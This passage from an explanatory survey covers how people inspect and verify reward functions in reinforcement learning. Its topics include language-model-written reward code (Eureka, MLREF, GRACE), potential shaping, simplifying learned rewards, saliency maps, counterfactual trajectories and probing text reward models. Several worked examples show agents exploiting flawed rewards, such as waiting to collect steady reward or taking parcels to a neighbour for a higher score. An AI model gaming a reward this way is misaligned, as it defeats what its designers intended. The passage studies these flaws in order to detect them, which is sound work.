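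They could also trace the low reward below 50 to the evidence for it, which cannot be done in a comparable way for a neural network. The leaf contained 30 steps from four trajectories. In 49 comparisons, one of these four trajectories was compared with a trajectory that had visited the neighbouring leaf instead, and the other trajectory was preferred every time.

These readers, however, recognised 43.3 as a fault because they had written the true formula themselves and knew the answer was 20. With real human preferences there would be no formula to check against, and a reader would need to know enough about flying to find 43.3 suspicious. The faults were also harmless here, since agents did slightly better with this tree than with the true formula. Reading a tree can therefore reveal that it differs from the intended reward, but not whether the difference will affect behaviour.

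### Code written by language models

Program code can express far more than a weighted sum or a short tree, and language models now write it quickly. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started the line of work in which a language model writes reward code and improves it over several rounds. Earlier systems had language models fill in templates.

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one and measures how well the agent does the task. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate, with a record of how each reward term and the task score changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues did five runs of five rounds each, producing 400 candidates per task. The resulting rewards did better than those written by human experts on 83% of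 the 29 simulated robot tasks.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, list several successors, including one that refines the code without training a new agent in every round. They also say that generated reward code must compile, run and match the original intent to be useful. A computer can check whether the code compiles and runs, but someone has to read it to judge whether it matches the intent.

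Eureka rewrites the whole function each time, so a useful part can disappear in the next version. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a permanent pool of reward modules. Every module has a name, a list of inputs and a written description of its purpose. The language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite a module, and the system returns to the previous pool if all the new versions perform badly. The reward is a weighted sum of selected modules.

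MLREF's average performance was 25.2% above the best competitor's on 7 locomotion tasks and 6.6% above it on 10 manipulation tasks, but it came first on only 4 of the locomotion tasks and 2 of the manipulation tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed the pool, performance on three test tasks fell to an average of 73% of the full system's.

Modules help the reader because each has a name and a stated purpose, and can be examined separately and followed from one version to the next. But the weighted sum brings back the problem of units, and Liu and colleagues note that modules differ in the size of their outputs. The weights combine the language model's assessment of each module with how closely the module's reward tracked performance during training. A large weight therefore doesn't mean that a designer considered the module important, nor does it measure how much the module contributes to the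 return.

### Recovering code from expert behaviour

Both systems need a score for how well an agent does the task, but often only recordings of someone doing it well are available. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) describes a method from Apple that recovers reward code from such recordings.

A language model first looks at expert trajectories and writes a set of reward functions in Python. The system then improves them by evolutionary search. It scores each function by how well it separates the states in expert trajectories from those in other trajectories, which at first come from an agent acting at random. The score uses

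D(s) = exp(r(s)) / (exp(r(s)) + π(a | s)),

which lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the reward r(s). Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action. A good reward function makes D high for expert states and low for the others.

In each generation, the system picks functions to change, favouring those that score well. The language model receives each function's code, examples of states the function scored wrongly, and the rewards it gave them, then writes a corrected version. The system keeps the best functions for the next generation. In some experiments, it also trains an agent on the best function so far and adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples. This can expose ways of earning reward that the random trajectories didn't contain.

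Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE in three settings. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, they used four tasks in which a body learns to move. They compared GRACE with agents trained on the true reward, and with GAIL and AIRL, two methods that fit a neural network to expert trajectories. The figures are average returns over five runs.

| Task | True reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
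|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE comes close to the true reward on Hopper and Ant, but the neural methods clearly beat it on Humanoid, whose states contain the most numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle to reason over such long lists of numbers. Recovering one reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

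BabyAI is a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, such as going to a red ball or opening a door. On all 20 tasks, GRACE did at least as well with 8 expert trajectories per task as GAIL did with 2,000. On 16 of them, it also matched or beat an agent trained on the true reward. The true reward is given only for success, whereas GRACE's code can also reward progress. On one task that required finding a door by its position, GRACE's success rate was 100%, compared with 39% for the true reward.

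The code perfectly separated expert states from the others on every BabyAI task, even on trajectories that the search had not used. But when the task was to open the door that matched the colour of a key, an agent trained with the code succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% with the true reward. Ranking the recorded states correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn the task from the rewards.

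The third setting was the clock app on an Android phone, with 28 expert recordings of setting a timer or using the stopwatch. The code again separated the recordings perfectly. Sapora and colleagues also trained agents on three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a simulated phone. They report the agents' success only as a curve averaged over the three tasks.

### Can a reader inspect and verify the code?

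Sapora and colleagues write that the resulting code "can be inspected and verified". They print several examples, so it is possible to try this.

The timer reward has about 220 lines, but most of them only find the time on the screen, and the rule itself is short. The agent gets 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing the first digits correctly, and 100 once all the digits match. According to a comment in the code, matching digits count as success even if the timer hasn't started, so a reader who wanted a running timer can see the mismatch immediately. Whether it is an error depends on what the user meant by "set a timer", which can't be determined from the code.

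The Hopper reward is shorter but harder to check. Its inputs are numbered rather than named, so a reader needs the simulator's documentation to find out what they measure. Some of the comments are also wrong. For example, the code subtracts 2.5 for every unit feature 0 is below zero and 2 for every unit above. It therefore penalises negative values slightly more than positive ones, but a comment describes a bonus for negative values. A reader can find this mistake by doing the arithmetic.

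Names can mislead in the same way. Ma and colleagues print a Eureka reward for turning an object in a robot hand, with a term named "angular velocity penalty". This term applies when the object spins faster than 0.5, but the penalty shrinks exponentially as the speed increases, from almost 0.2 a step just above 0.5 to about 0.001 at 1.5. It therefore barely penalises fast spinning, which the name suggests it should discourage most.

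A careful reader of reward code can tell which inputs the reward depends on, how much reward each line gives, and whether names and comments match the arithmetic. They can also notice missing conditions. For a BabyAI task with two doors, GRACE often produced code that didn't check the order in which the agent had to open them, and a reader who knew the instruction could spot the omission.

Long-run behaviour, however, depends partly on things that are not in the code. One of the printed BabyAI rewards gives the agent 100 for facing its target. Until then, it gives 1/(1 + d) at every step, where d is the distance to the target, to encourage the agent to approach. Both terms look sensible, but an agent that stays next to its target and faces away gets 0.5 at every step. It would lose this steady reward by facing the target, because that ends the episode.

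The agent faces the same choice as the delivery robot, with 0.5 for waiting instead of the reward for a lap and 100 for turning instead of the reward for a delivery. Sapora and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so delaying the 100 by one step reduces its discounted value by about 0.1 but adds 0.5 for waiting. Without a time limit, waiting forever would yield 0.5/0.001 = 500. Their episodes last at most 100 steps, so the best plan is to wait until the last step and then turn. An agent that waits for 90 steps before turning gets about 134, compared with 100 for turning immediately.

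Trained agents may never discover this plan. They succeeded every time on several tasks of this kind, but an agent that waits and then turns also counts as a success, so the success rates don't show whether any agents waited. A reader of the reward code could find the incentive only by combining the 0.5 with the discount factor and the rule that ends the episode, neither of which is in that code. Rewarding the agent for each reduction in distance, rather than for being close, would remove the reason to wait.

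## Rewriting a reward as a simpler one with the same optimal behaviour

A bonus for getting nearer to a target can help an agent during training. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out what form such bonuses can take without changing which policies are best. Their result, known as potential shaping, also lets someone with an unreadable reward add or remove bonuses of this form until the reward is easier to read, without changing its optimal policies.

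### Potential shaping

Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. The shaped reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If Φ is minus the distance to the target and γ is close to 1, the added part is almost exactly the reduction in distance.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, with the usual discounting:

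(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and so on down the line. A sum that collapses like this is called a telescoping sum, and only its two ends survive:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the trajectory never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), goes to zero because γⁿ does. If the episode ends, we require the end state to have potential 0, so the term is again zero. In both cases, the new return is the old one minus Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. This holds for any dynamics, because the argument doesn't use them.

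The delivery robot example shows why the end state needs potential 0. With γ = 0.95, suppose the junction has potential 0 and the end has potential 12. A delivery now gives a reward of 10 + 0.95 × 12 = 21.4, more than the 20 from endless laps, so the robot delivers. Later steps would cancel the extra 11.4 if the episode continued, but the episode ends at delivery.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that, conversely, potential shaping is the only addition to a reward that is guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour when nothing is known about the dynamics. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) recount this result in *Calculus on MDPs* and strengthen it. They show that potential shaping remains the only such addition even when certain transitions are known to be impossible, as long as the agent could have control over which of the remaining next states it reaches. Other additions may preserve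 optimal behaviour in one environment and change it in another. For example, adding 0.2 to the reward for each lap changes nothing when the circuit is safe, because the robot laps anyway. With a 6% chance of a breakdown per lap, the same addition raises the value of endless laps from 9.3 to 11.2, and a robot that would have delivered keeps lapping.

### Three versions of the robot's reward

With γ = 0.95 and a potential of 0 at the end, the only free choice is the junction's potential, c. The reward for delivery then becomes 10 − c, and the reward for a lap becomes 1 + 0.95c − c = 1 − 0.05c.

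| Potential c | Deliver | Lap | Endless laps | Total absolute reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 20 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In every row, endless laps beat an immediate delivery by 10, so the robot laps for ever.

A potential of 10 gives the smallest total absolute reward of any potential. The reward is now half a point for each lap and nothing for a delivery, so a reader can see what the robot will do without algebra. However, this version hides that the designers wanted parcels delivered. An engineer looking for mistakes also needs the original, because the mistake is the mismatch between a reward of 10 for delivery and a robot that never delivers.

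The 0.5 also depends on the discount factor γ, and a shaped reward is equivalent to the original only for the γ used in the shaping. With a potential of 10, the shaped reward is 0 for a delivery and 10γ − 9 for a lap. The lap reward is positive above γ = 0.9 and negative below it, which is where the robot's behaviour switches. At γ = 0.8 a lap earns −1 and the robot delivers, as it would under the original reward. But a robot trained with γ = 0.8 on the version with 0.5 per lap would lap.

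### The advantage function

A potential of 20 is the junction's optimal value, meaning the highest expected return available from there. If every state's potential is its optimal value V*(s), the shaped reward for an action, averaged over next states, is

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where Q* is the Q-value under an optimal policy. This difference is called the advantage function. The best action in each state has advantage 0. Any other action has a negative number, which is the return the agent loses by taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards. For the robot, delivering instead of lapping loses 10.

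A person can read this reward one action at a time, without thinking ahead, because it already accounts for later rewards. Computing it requires first finding V* with value iteration or another planning method.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the advantage function is the same for every shaped version of a reward. Shaping lowers a state's value and all its Q-values by Φ(s), so the difference between them, which is the advantage, doesn't change. In all three rows of the table, the advantage is −10 for delivery and 0 for a lap.

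The advantage function changes if the dynamics change. Suppose each lap has a 10% chance of ending in a breakdown. With the junction's potential still at 20, a lap that ends in a breakdown has a shaped reward of 1 − 20 = −19, and other laps still have 0. The average for a lap is −1.9, compared with −10 for a delivery, but endless laps have a return of −13.1, so delivering is optimal. The shaped reward is still equivalent to the original, but its values are no longer advantages, so choosing the action with the higher immediate reward would wrongly favour the lap.

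The sparse version looks better in the robot's problem than it usually is, because the robot has to choose in only one state. Consider a maze where reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, with γ = 0.9. At a fork ten steps from the exit, both turns give 0, so the reader has to trace the corridors to know which one the agent will take. The advantage function makes the fork easy to read, since a wrong turn that adds two steps has a value of about −0.07, but most squares in the maze now have nonzero values. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) describe the same trade-off in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Shaping with the optimal value makes the best action in the long run also the best one immediately, but it produces a dense reward that they consider less interpretable.

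### Rescaling and redistribution

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same under any dynamics and discount factor.

Adding the same number to every reward is guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour only if the agent cannot affect how long the episode lasts. Subtracting 1 from both of the robot's rewards leaves 9 for a delivery and 0 for a lap, and a robot with γ = 0.95 would switch to delivering. In a task that never ends, the subtraction would be potential shaping with the same potential in every state.

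Skalse and colleagues describe another change, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same:

Σ p(s′ | s, a) · r′(s, a, s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · r(s, a, s′), for every state and action.

Jenner and Gleave also list it as an option for simplifying rewards. It leaves every Q-value unchanged, but only while the dynamics stay the same. If each lap has a 10% chance of ending in a breakdown, a reward of 10 for laps that do and 0 for laps that don't averages 1 per lap, the same as the original reward, so the robot behaves identically. Anyone reading this reward would think the designers wanted breakdowns. If a mechanic then fixed the fault, laps would earn no reward and the robot would deliver, whereas under the original reward it would go back to lapping.

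The reward for an impossible outcome can take any value without changing the optimal behaviour, which is why the checkpoint and junction weights of 3 and −2 were equivalent to 1 and 0 on a safe circuit.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward and any old and new dynamics, redistribution under the old dynamics can give an action any average reward under the new ones wherever the two differ. For example, suppose a lap gives a reward of 109 if it ends in a breakdown and −11 if it doesn't. The average is still 1 at a 10% breakdown rate, but it falls to −5 at 5%. A reward simplified this way is therefore unreliable once the environment changes.

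### Why learned rewards may contain shaping

A learning algorithm may return a simple reward with a confusing potential added, because its data cannot rule the potential out. Suppose a person demonstrates a task imperfectly and makes worse mistakes less often. In one common model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × advantage), where β sets how careful the person is. Since shaping leaves advantages unchanged, the demonstrations are equally likely under every shaped version of the person's reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that even unlimited demonstrations of this kind determine the reward only up to shaping and redistribution. A demonstrator with any of the three rewards in the robot's table would lap and deliver in the same proportions.

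Comparisons can reveal more. If people compare pieces of trajectories of any length, including single steps, and choose with the noise that the standard model assumes, then unlimited data determine the reward of every possible transition. When they compare only whole trajectories from the start, shaping remains undetectable if all starting states have the same potential. Both results assume unlimited data from people who fit the model exactly. With a limited number of real answers, the inferred reward will also have errors, in addition to any ambiguity that remains.

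### Searching for the simplest version

Jenner and Gleave turned this freedom into a method for making learned rewards readable, which they call preprocessing. It has four steps:

1. Choose which rewards count as equivalent. They used potential shaping, because it is safe under all dynamics. They left out rescaling because their plots can show rewards of any size.
2. Choose a cost that is low for readable rewards.
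3. Search for the potential that gives the lowest cost, using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the potential in the direction that reduces the cost fastest.
4. Plot the resulting reward.

Two kinds of cost have been tried. The sparsity cost is the average absolute reward over a set of transitions, so it favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Counting the non-zero rewards would be more direct, but gradient descent can't use a count, and learned rewards are noisy, so almost none of their values are exactly zero. The smoothness cost is the average absolute difference between the rewards of consecutive steps, so it favours rewards whose trend a person can follow over time. Each cost also has a version that replaces the absolute value x with log(1 + x), which penalises a few large values less.

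For the robot, the sparsity cost is proportional to |10 − c| + |1 − 0.05c|. Starting from c = 0, gradient descent increases c to 10 and stops there, because past 10 the delivery reward is negative and its size grows faster than the lap reward shrinks.

Jenner and Gleave don't claim that either cost function captures readability. A reward may be easy to understand for another reason, such as taking only two values in two regions of the map. They suggest running the search with several cost functions and letting the user choose among the results. The search only needs to evaluate the reward, so it works on any neural network without access to its weights.

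### What the experiments found

Jenner and Gleave first tested preprocessing in a 10 × 10 grid, where a single picture can show the reward for every move. They used one reward that gives 1 at a goal in the corner and another that favours a diagonal path to the goal. They disguised both with shaping, where the potential was the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random numbers. Preprocessing recovered a reward close to the original in each case. It worked even for the path reward, which isn't sparse, because the disguised versions scored still worse on the measure that preprocessing minimises.

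These disguised rewards were built to be equivalent to simple ones. As a harder test, Jenner and Gleave trained reward models on artificial demonstrations and comparisons generated from the same two rewards. The models trained on comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, although the goal tended to stand out somewhat more. The models trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward, and shaping couldn't remove the difference.

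They also used mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. Position and speed vary continuously, so they couldn't plot every transition and plotted the reward over time during five expert episodes. They trained one model on comparisons based on the true reward, and another on comparisons based on the true reward shaped with its optimal value, to imitate people who give credit for partial progress. Preprocessing made both models' curves much simpler, especially for the model trained on shaped preferences, but they remained noisy. The sparsity cost worked better than the smoothness cost.

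Jenner and Gleave infer that this leftover noise probably reflects real errors in the learned reward, because if the model had learned the true reward plus some shaping, the search should have been able to remove the shaping. They checked this by running the search on the true mountain car reward after shaping it by hand. The search recovered the true reward, apart from a constant, when they used either of two simple potentials. When they used a more complicated one, it simplified the reward a lot but not completely.

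The inference is stronger for the grid than for mountain car because the grid's potential has a separate adjustable number for every square, so it can undo any shaping. In mountain car, the potential is usually a small neural network, and some of what looks like error could be shaping that the search failed to remove. In both settings, the evidence that the simplified rewards are easier to read is the plots. Jenner and Gleave didn't measure whether other people understood these rewards better.

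Noise that shaping can't remove may not change behaviour. For example, shaping can't remove an error that adds 0.2 per lap, but on a safe circuit this error doesn't change what the robot does.

### Is this the right notion of equivalence?

Jenner and Gleave acknowledge that their method can mislead users about training, because two rewards with the same optimal policies can be very different to train on. In an example from Devidze and colleagues, an agent on a line has to pick up a key near one end and carry it to a goal at the other. The agent never learned the task from a reward given only at the goal, but it learned quickly after they shaped that reward with an approximate optimal value. Simplifying the shaped reward back to the sparse one would preserve the optimal policy, but someone who saw only the sparse reward could wrongly expect training to fail. Jenner and Gleave think this problem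 matters most where training is difficult. They expect it to be significant only when the users are trained practitioners, because working out how shaping affects training is hard.

For other purposes, potential shaping allows too few changes. It preserves the optimal policies under every possible dynamics, but most users care about only a few environments. An engineer who knows that certain parts of the dynamics will stay fixed could use a larger class of changes and might find a simpler reward.

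Skalse and colleagues worked out how much a reward can change without changing the optimal behaviour when the dynamics are fixed. Any reward with the same optimal actions in every state qualifies. One such reward gives 0 for each optimal action and −1 for every other action. It is very easy to read, but it is just the optimal policy written as numbers. It omits how bad each mistake is and what the agent should do if the dynamics change, for example if a wall moves. Potential shaping preserves both, along with the ranking of imperfect policies, which matters because training often stops short of the optimum.

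Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to treating equivalence as a yes-or-no question because the answer depends on what the rewards are used for, is often hard to check, and, when it is no, doesn't show whether the difference is trivial or disastrous. They propose measuring the loss from using the wrong reward in a given application, and choosing whatever minimises the worst-case loss consistent with the data. Suppose someone summarises the robot's reward as "only deliveries count" and acts on it. With γ = 0.905, endless laps are worth 10.5, so delivering at once loses about 0.5. With γ = 0.95 it loses 10. The summary isn't equivalent to the reward in either case, but with γ = 0.905 it is nearly good enough. Other researchers have used the equivalence classes to define how far apart two rewards are, ignoring differences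 due to shaping.

### Designing a sparse reward from the start

Preprocessing starts with an existing reward, whereas Devidze and colleagues design a new one for a task whose optimal policies they have already computed. Their method, ExpRD, looks for a reward that is nonzero in only a few states but still makes training fast. Its intended uses include educational games, where the learner is a person who has to understand the rewards.

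The user sets a limit B on how many states besides the goal may have a reward. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward must also be optimal under the original. This requirement is weaker than the one potential shaping meets, because it allows some of the original optimal policies to stop being optimal.

Within these limits, ExpRD maximises what Devidze and colleagues call informativeness. For each state, it calculates the best action's lead over each wrong action, counting only rewards in the next few steps, and compares this with the lead over an infinite horizon. Any shortfall makes the reward less informative. Under the robot's original reward, a lap is 9 behind delivery on immediate reward but 10 ahead in the long run, so the shortfall is 19. The shortfall is 9.5 for the version with 0.5 per lap and zero for the advantage function. ExpRD searches by adding one state at a time,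 each time choosing the one that increases informativeness most.

They tested ExpRD on a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, where one move in ten went wrong at random and the original reward gave 10 for a single action at the goal. For comparison, they wrote a reward by hand that gave 1 for correct actions and −1 for wrong ones in five important squares, such as the entrances to rooms. Agents trained on the handwritten reward learned suboptimal behaviour. Given the same five squares, ExpRD chose values that avoided this. When it also chose the squares, three were enough to do about as well.

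In the key task, with a limit of five groups of neighbouring positions, ExpRD assigned a large reward to picking up the key. A reader can recognise this as a necessary step, though the original reward function gave no reward for it. However, the original reward in both tasks was sparser than anything ExpRD produced, so the method gives up some sparseness for faster training. Its guarantee also depends on the transition probabilities of the environment for which the reward was designed. If someone moved the walls between the rooms, potential shaping would still preserve the optimal policies, but a reward from ExpRD might not.

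## Probing a learned reward with surrogates, saliency maps and counterfactuals

Engineers often have to judge a reward network that nobody designed to be readable. They may be able to simplify it first, but Jenner and Gleave found that learned rewards stayed noisy afterwards. They can also test the network as it is by scoring any transition, changing one part of the input to see how far the score moves, or tracing the score back through the network's layers. Most of these tests need no planning, so they work even when nobody can compute the optimal behaviour. But they only show how the network assigns scores, and someone still has to work out how those scores would affect an agent's behaviour.

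### Fitting a simpler model to the network

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. To build one for a reward network, you score a large sample of transitions with the network and fit, say, a small decision tree to the scores. The agent still trains on the network, so the tree can't make the agent worse, as it might if it replaced the network as the reward. However, the tree may misrepresent how the network scores transitions.

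Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos applied this idea in *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). This description follows *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, by Michaud, Gleave and Stuart Russell. Russell and Santos fitted decision trees to a reward function and used two standard tools, Gini importance and LIME, to rank its features by importance, both globally (across all states) and locally (for single states). Gini importance measures how much a feature's tests help a tree separate its data. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records the outputs, and fits a simple model that holds only near that input. They claimed that if the local and global rankings agree well, people can trust them as an explanation of the reward.

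A surrogate can agree well with a network overall and still miss a rare fault. Suppose a network has learned the delivery robot's reward correctly, except that it gives 30 for leaving the parcel at a neighbour's door, which happened in 1 of 200 recorded deliveries. A small tree that puts all deliveries in one leaf gives them the average, 10.1. This is almost exactly right for the other 199 deliveries, and the local and global rankings would agree there too. But 30 is more than the 20 the robot would get from endless laps at γ = 0.95, so a robot trained on the network would take every parcel to the neighbour. Training steers an agent towards the highest scores it can find, which may be where a surrogate fitted to ordinary data is least accurate.

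### Saliency and occlusion maps

Michaud and colleagues therefore probed the networks directly. They used two kinds of map to show how sensitive the reward is to each part of the input:

- A gradient map shows the size of the derivative ∂R/∂x for each input x, which is how fast the reward changes when x changes slightly. It works well when each input matters on its own.
- An occlusion map comes from blurring one patch of an image at a time and recording how much the reward changes. It suits video games, where an object covers many pixels and no single pixel matters much.

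Several other popular methods performed poorly in this setting. A saliency map gives only suggestive evidence of what a network does, so the researchers checked their guesses with counterfactual inputs, transitions they made by hand.

Michaud and colleagues fitted their networks to the true reward on transitions from an expert agent, which should be easier than learning from noisy human judgements. The networks still learned odd rules. In one small grid world, the agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal square, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The network receives one picture from before the move and one from after it. It needs the first picture to apply the true rule, because the agent covers the goal in the second. The gradient map showed that the network mostly ignored the first picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to give 0 if a goal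 is visible after the move and 1 if none is.

The handmade inputs supported this guess. Erasing the goal made the network give a score of about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. Adding a second goal made it give about 0 for reaching one of them, because the other was still visible. With many goals visible, the score was negative. The shortcut is almost always right on the original task, so comparing the network's scores with the true reward on ordinary data would not have revealed it.

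The fault also did little damage in a version of the grid with goals in both corners. The network gave a reward of around 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else. Agents trained on these rewards got almost the same return as agents trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues point out that another change to the grid could be disastrous. If touching some object removed all the goals, the network would reward the agent for touching it, and the agent would earn nothing under the true reward.

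Occlusion maps revealed another shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest. The reward is 1 whenever the player scores a point, and the score display affected the network's output more than any other part of the screen. In Breakout, the ball had the most effect, because the score display updates one step too late to help. When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became much noisier.

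The saliency maps correctly predicted which network's scores would change, but not how well agents would do. The table gives the trained agents' returns under the true reward.

| Game | Score display | Agent trained on the true reward | Agent trained on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest | removed | 934 | 540 |

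Removing the display lowered every return, even for agents trained on the true reward, so the fair comparison is within each row. In Seaquest, the agent trained on the network got 41% of the return of the agent trained on the true reward with the display, and 58% without it. In Breakout, where the network's output hadn't changed, the share fell from 39% to 35%. These figures come without error margins and the differences may be chance, but they provide no evidence that removing the display made the Seaquest network less useful for training.

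Michaud and colleagues conclude that rewards may need different tools from policies. The existing tools treat every change in output as equally important. This is reasonable for a policy, whose output is what the agent does, but not for a reward, where a large change can leave behaviour the same and a small one can alter it. Multiplying both of the delivery robot's rewards by 100 changes every score but not the robot's behaviour. With γ = 0.95, raising the lap reward from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the value of endless laps from 9.8 to 10.2, and the robot stops delivering. They suggest that new tools could build on the formal distances between rewards, which are unaffected by harmless changes.

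They still think rewards are worth examining directly, because an objective can be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. They borrow Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a passenger in a strange city who can't predict the driver's turns but can predict that they will arrive at the airport. They also warn against a false sense of security, since a probe can find a fault but can't guarantee there are none.

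### Counterfactual trajectories

Handmade inputs take time to construct, and they may show situations that could never occur. Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, automated the search for revealing comparisons. Each explanation shows two short trajectories that start in the same state but continue with different actions, and gives the network's average reward per step for each. For example, if a car gets 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, a reader may guess that the reward discourages swerving. Both trajectories come from taking actions in a simulator, so neither can contain an unreachable state.

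To find good pairs, they score each candidate on six criteria:

- Validity: the two average rewards are far apart.
- Proximity: the trajectories are otherwise similar in the agent's positions, its actions and the objects around it.
- Diversity: the pair differs from earlier pairs in its length, its starting time and whether the alternative scores higher or lower than the original.
- State importance: the pair starts in a state where the agent's policy strongly prefers some actions to others.
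- Realisticness: the alternative scores high compared with the original, because a trained agent would then be more likely to do it.
- Sparsity: both trajectories are short.

They rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and combine them in a weighted sum. The search for the pair with the highest sum adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. It takes each state of an original trajectory as a possible starting point and builds an alternative from there, one action at a time:

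1. Pick a partial trajectory that still has untried actions, favouring those that have led to good explanations and those that the search has rarely visited.
2. Extend it by an untried action.
3. Continue with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step, and score the resulting pair on the six criteria.
4. Use the score to update the estimates for all the partial trajectories along the way.

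After ten rounds, the search takes the action with the best estimate and begins again from there, until it chooses to stop. It then keeps the best pair from all the starting points. For comparison, Wehner and colleagues tried a simpler method that departs from the original for three steps and then follows the agent's policy, and a baseline that picks everything at random.

This method still requires some solving for behaviour, because the original trajectories, the state-importance criterion and a rule that discards very unlikely actions all need a policy trained on the reward. In the experiment, the learning algorithm produced such a policy together with the reward. The simulator must also be able to return to earlier states, which isn't always possible.

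The experiments tested the explanations in a grid world that represents a burning building, with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023), an earlier thesis on the same experiments, gives the true reward as 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step spent using the extinguisher. An algorithm learned a reward network from 1,000 demonstrations by an agent trained on this reward. Each method then produced 1,000 explanations of the network.

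The researchers used a second neural network in place of human readers and trained it on 800 explanations from one method. Its inputs were 46 handmade features of each trajectory, such as the average distance from some object. It learned to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference within each pair. The researchers then measured how closely its predictions correlated with the real scores on 600 new pairs, 200 from each method. The last three rows of the table come from a separate run, in which the researchers varied the weights of the criteria at random.

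| | Tree search | Depart and continue | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for single trajectories | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Correlation for differences within pairs | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Average quality score | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Average length in steps | 2.76 | 4.96 | 7.41 |
| Seconds per explanation | 14.86 | 5.46 | 0.04 |

The surrogate learned more from carefully chosen pairs than from random ones. But its predictions had a correlation of only 0.6 with the rewards, so they account for about 36% of the variation. This may be partly because the reward network often gave different scores to situations that seemed similar.

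Wehner reports that the stand-in did much better on new pairs from the method that had supplied its training examples, with a correlation of at least 0.95 even for the random method. So the stand-in learned patterns that hold for one kind of trajectory and only partly for others. A third of the pairs in the combined test also came from the same method as the training examples, so the correlation on wholly unfamiliar pairs might be below 0.6.

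To find out which criteria matter, Wehner and colleagues generated explanations with 30 random sets of weights. The stand-in learned most when validity had a high weight, while the weight on sparsity made little difference or slightly hurt learning. Like Wehner and colleagues, I wouldn't apply the sparsity result to people, because they can't compare dozens of features at once as a neural network can. The experiment also covered only one reward in one environment.

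An average reward over a few steps also leaves out long-run reward. With γ = 0.95, the trained delivery robot laps forever, so an explanation might show three laps with an average of 1 next to an immediate delivery with an average of 10. Both numbers are correct, and the pair would score very well on validity, but a reader would probably think the robot had made a mistake.

### Scoring every one-word answer

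For a reward model that scores text, you can test every possible answer if the answers are short enough. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten publicly available reward models. Their vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that language models write in. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied each token in turn as the answer, and ranked the scores.

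Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. The first gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs, profanities and words for violence. The second ranked "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The second, for instance, gave "homosexuals" −11.3, compared with 3.4 for "freedom". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data. An engineer can find a fault like this in the ranking without training a language model.

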